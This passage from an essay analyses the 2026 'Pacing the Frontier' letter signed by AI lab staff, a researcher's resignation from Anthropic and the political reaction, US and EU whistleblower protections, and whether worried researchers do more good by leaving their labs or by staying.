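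Other signers were much less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, feared that a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred planning ahead to improvising in a crisis. A signature therefore shows that someone wanted the option of slowing down, a weaker wish than the one Samuel Marks attributed to many of his colleagues.

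thezvi relays a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures by each company's staff on LinkedIn. The result was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The totals probably include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and people who agree with a letter often don't sign it, so the shares are a poor measure of concern among researchers. Across the three companies they came to about 4%, close to the share of Google's staff who had signed the Maven letter. The outcomes differed because the Google protesters asked their employer for something it could do at once, while the signers of 2026 asked a government to begin a difficult international project.

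Both leading companies endorsed the request. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI progress, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the same need. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees at those companies thus risked little by signing, so the letter is weaker evidence of willingness to oppose an employer than the Maven protest was. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signers withheld their names.

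Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement's wording was far too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, and who begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. thezvi agreed that the text understated the danger but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter version.

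The letter may matter most for what rivals learn about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. For a laboratory in the assurance game described earlier, a rival's signatures are weak evidence that the rival would slow down too, because the rival gave up almost nothing by signing.

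### After Coxon resigned

Six weeks after he signed the letter, Coxon resigned and objected publicly. His thread of 8 September 2026 had more than 90 million views within 24 hours, Exame reports. Its clearest effect was that Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with him in replies. Both probably already held these views, but his resignation gave them an occasion to state them bluntly while still employed.

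Politicians reacted almost as quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that by the following afternoon Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused AI companies of a blind race to build a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for colleagues. But Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Lieu's idea was not new. The response from Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, is better evidence that Coxon had some effect. Cruz strongly favours racing China, yet he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

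The Senate then considered several bills at once. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, describes negotiations over a duty of care. AI developers would have to show on request that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test their products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill.

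On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill that would require advanced AI models to have an emergency off switch. His fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

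The attention had produced little legislation by the end of the year. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But on 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. Coxon's resignation can hardly explain the voters' concern, since The National noted in its report on the resignation that electricity bills and fears about jobs had already made AI a central issue in the elections.

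Much had already happened before Coxon posted his thread. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and Altman had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials by late July. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in August. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Pachocki's warning against maximum speed also appeared shortly before the thread.

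Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared four days after Coxon's thread. According to Hindustan Times, he told reporters that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but the essay gives other reasons, including the Hugging Face incident. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or reception more than its content.

It is also unclear whether Coxon delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing. Altman said after the resignation that going public in 2026 would be inadvisable because of growing concern about safety. The Israeli business newspaper Globes, in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, left open whether Coxon had stopped the listing or had only prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. The second is more likely, because Nolan reported the day after the thread that the timetable had already slipped towards 2027.

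According to Exame, Coxon also told Time magazine that the Hugging Face break-in was among the events that led him to leave. The break-in therefore helps explain both his resignation and the alarm that followed, some of which would probably have arisen without him. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in February, before the break-in, and no comparable alarm followed. Sharma was also vaguer about his reasons, so timing may not fully explain the difference. A researcher who resigns in a quieter month, or without senior colleagues who publicly agree, would probably get a response more like the one Sharma got.

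### What the law protects

A researcher who wants to report a danger and keep her job needs legal protection, which is weak in most of the United States. The country has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the rules for private companies generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. Their example is an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government agency. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person, because letting a dangerous test go ahead may not have been illegal.

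California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it, and it requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But the danger has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility in this way.

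Lena, who tests models for dangerous behaviour, would probably qualify as a covered employee, while Mara, who does pretraining, might not. But the catastrophe rule would not protect even Lena if she reported thirty misused passwords a day. She would have a stronger claim to protection if she reported that her laboratory had ignored a limit in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow those frameworks and protects covered employees who report violations of the law.

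The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. They must usually report within the organisation or to an authority before going public, unless the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. These rules are useful to staff in Dublin or Paris but of little practical help to a researcher in San Francisco, because a European court could not easily get her job back.

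The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. That standard comes from the rules for federal employees, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

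The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that current and former employees and independent contractors would have six years to file a claim. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November.

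None of this would have helped Coxon much. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from retaliation by their employers, and he left by choice. If Anthropic had fired him for going to a regulator, such a law might have helped him recover the shares he lost, but no whistleblower law compensates people for shares they give up by resigning.

### Leaving or staying

People who fear the same danger disagree about whether to leave. Some argue that researchers who leave take their skill out of the race and warn the public that something is wrong. Leaving may also clear a person's judgment. Shaya Zarkesh noticed only after leaving Anthropic how motivated his reasoning had been. Others argue that cautious people can still influence decisions from inside, and that a company may become more reckless without them, as the Nigerian railways got worse without their most demanding customers.

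For example, suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 senior researchers would object to a risky launch, and managers will postpone it if at least 25 do. Ten of the objectors resign. If their replacements are as likely to object as the original 100 were, three of them will, which makes 23 objectors in all, and the launch goes ahead. It would still be postponed if the resignations persuaded at least two more of the remaining staff to object. But if managers required 35 objectors, the launch would go ahead even if nobody resigned, and the resignations would have to persuade twelve more people to object before managers postponed it.

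Hirschman also pointed out that parents who move a child to a private school still live in a society that the public schools help to shape. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a laboratory still lives in the world that its models change, which gives her a reason to stay and push for change. Hirschman warned that this reason can make people stay too long, because the worse an organisation becomes, the more harm they think leaving would do.

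He also described officials in President Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, listened politely and carried on as before. Hubinger and Marks can say in public that their employer may be helping to build something that kills everyone, and keep their jobs. Anthropic may be unusually open to criticism, or it may have learned that such criticism changes little.

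The effect of leaving also depends on where the researcher goes. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over the speed of the race and ended up adding a competitor to it. Joe Benton left the race but stayed in safety work by moving to METR.

The argument for leaving is stronger for a pretraining researcher than for a safety researcher. When Coxon stopped working on pretraining, Anthropic lost some of its ability to make models more capable, at least until it replaced him. If Marks left, the company would mainly become less cautious. This assumes that Marks's work reduces the danger more than it helps to sell the product, which is disputed.

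The public list of people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could help settle some of this, because it identifies a large group of worried staff who can be compared over time with colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign. Coxon and Bilal Chughtai both signed, and both had announced their departures by mid-September. If signers leave much faster than other staff over the next two years, the laboratories are losing their most cautious people. It would then matter how long their posts stayed empty and whether their replacements objected as often.

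Embedded evaluators could count the internal objections that delayed or changed a project before and after prominent departures. If the number fell, and no new law or public commitment made up for it, the advice to stay would look right. If objections had rarely changed anything even before the departures, a researcher would give up little influence by leaving.
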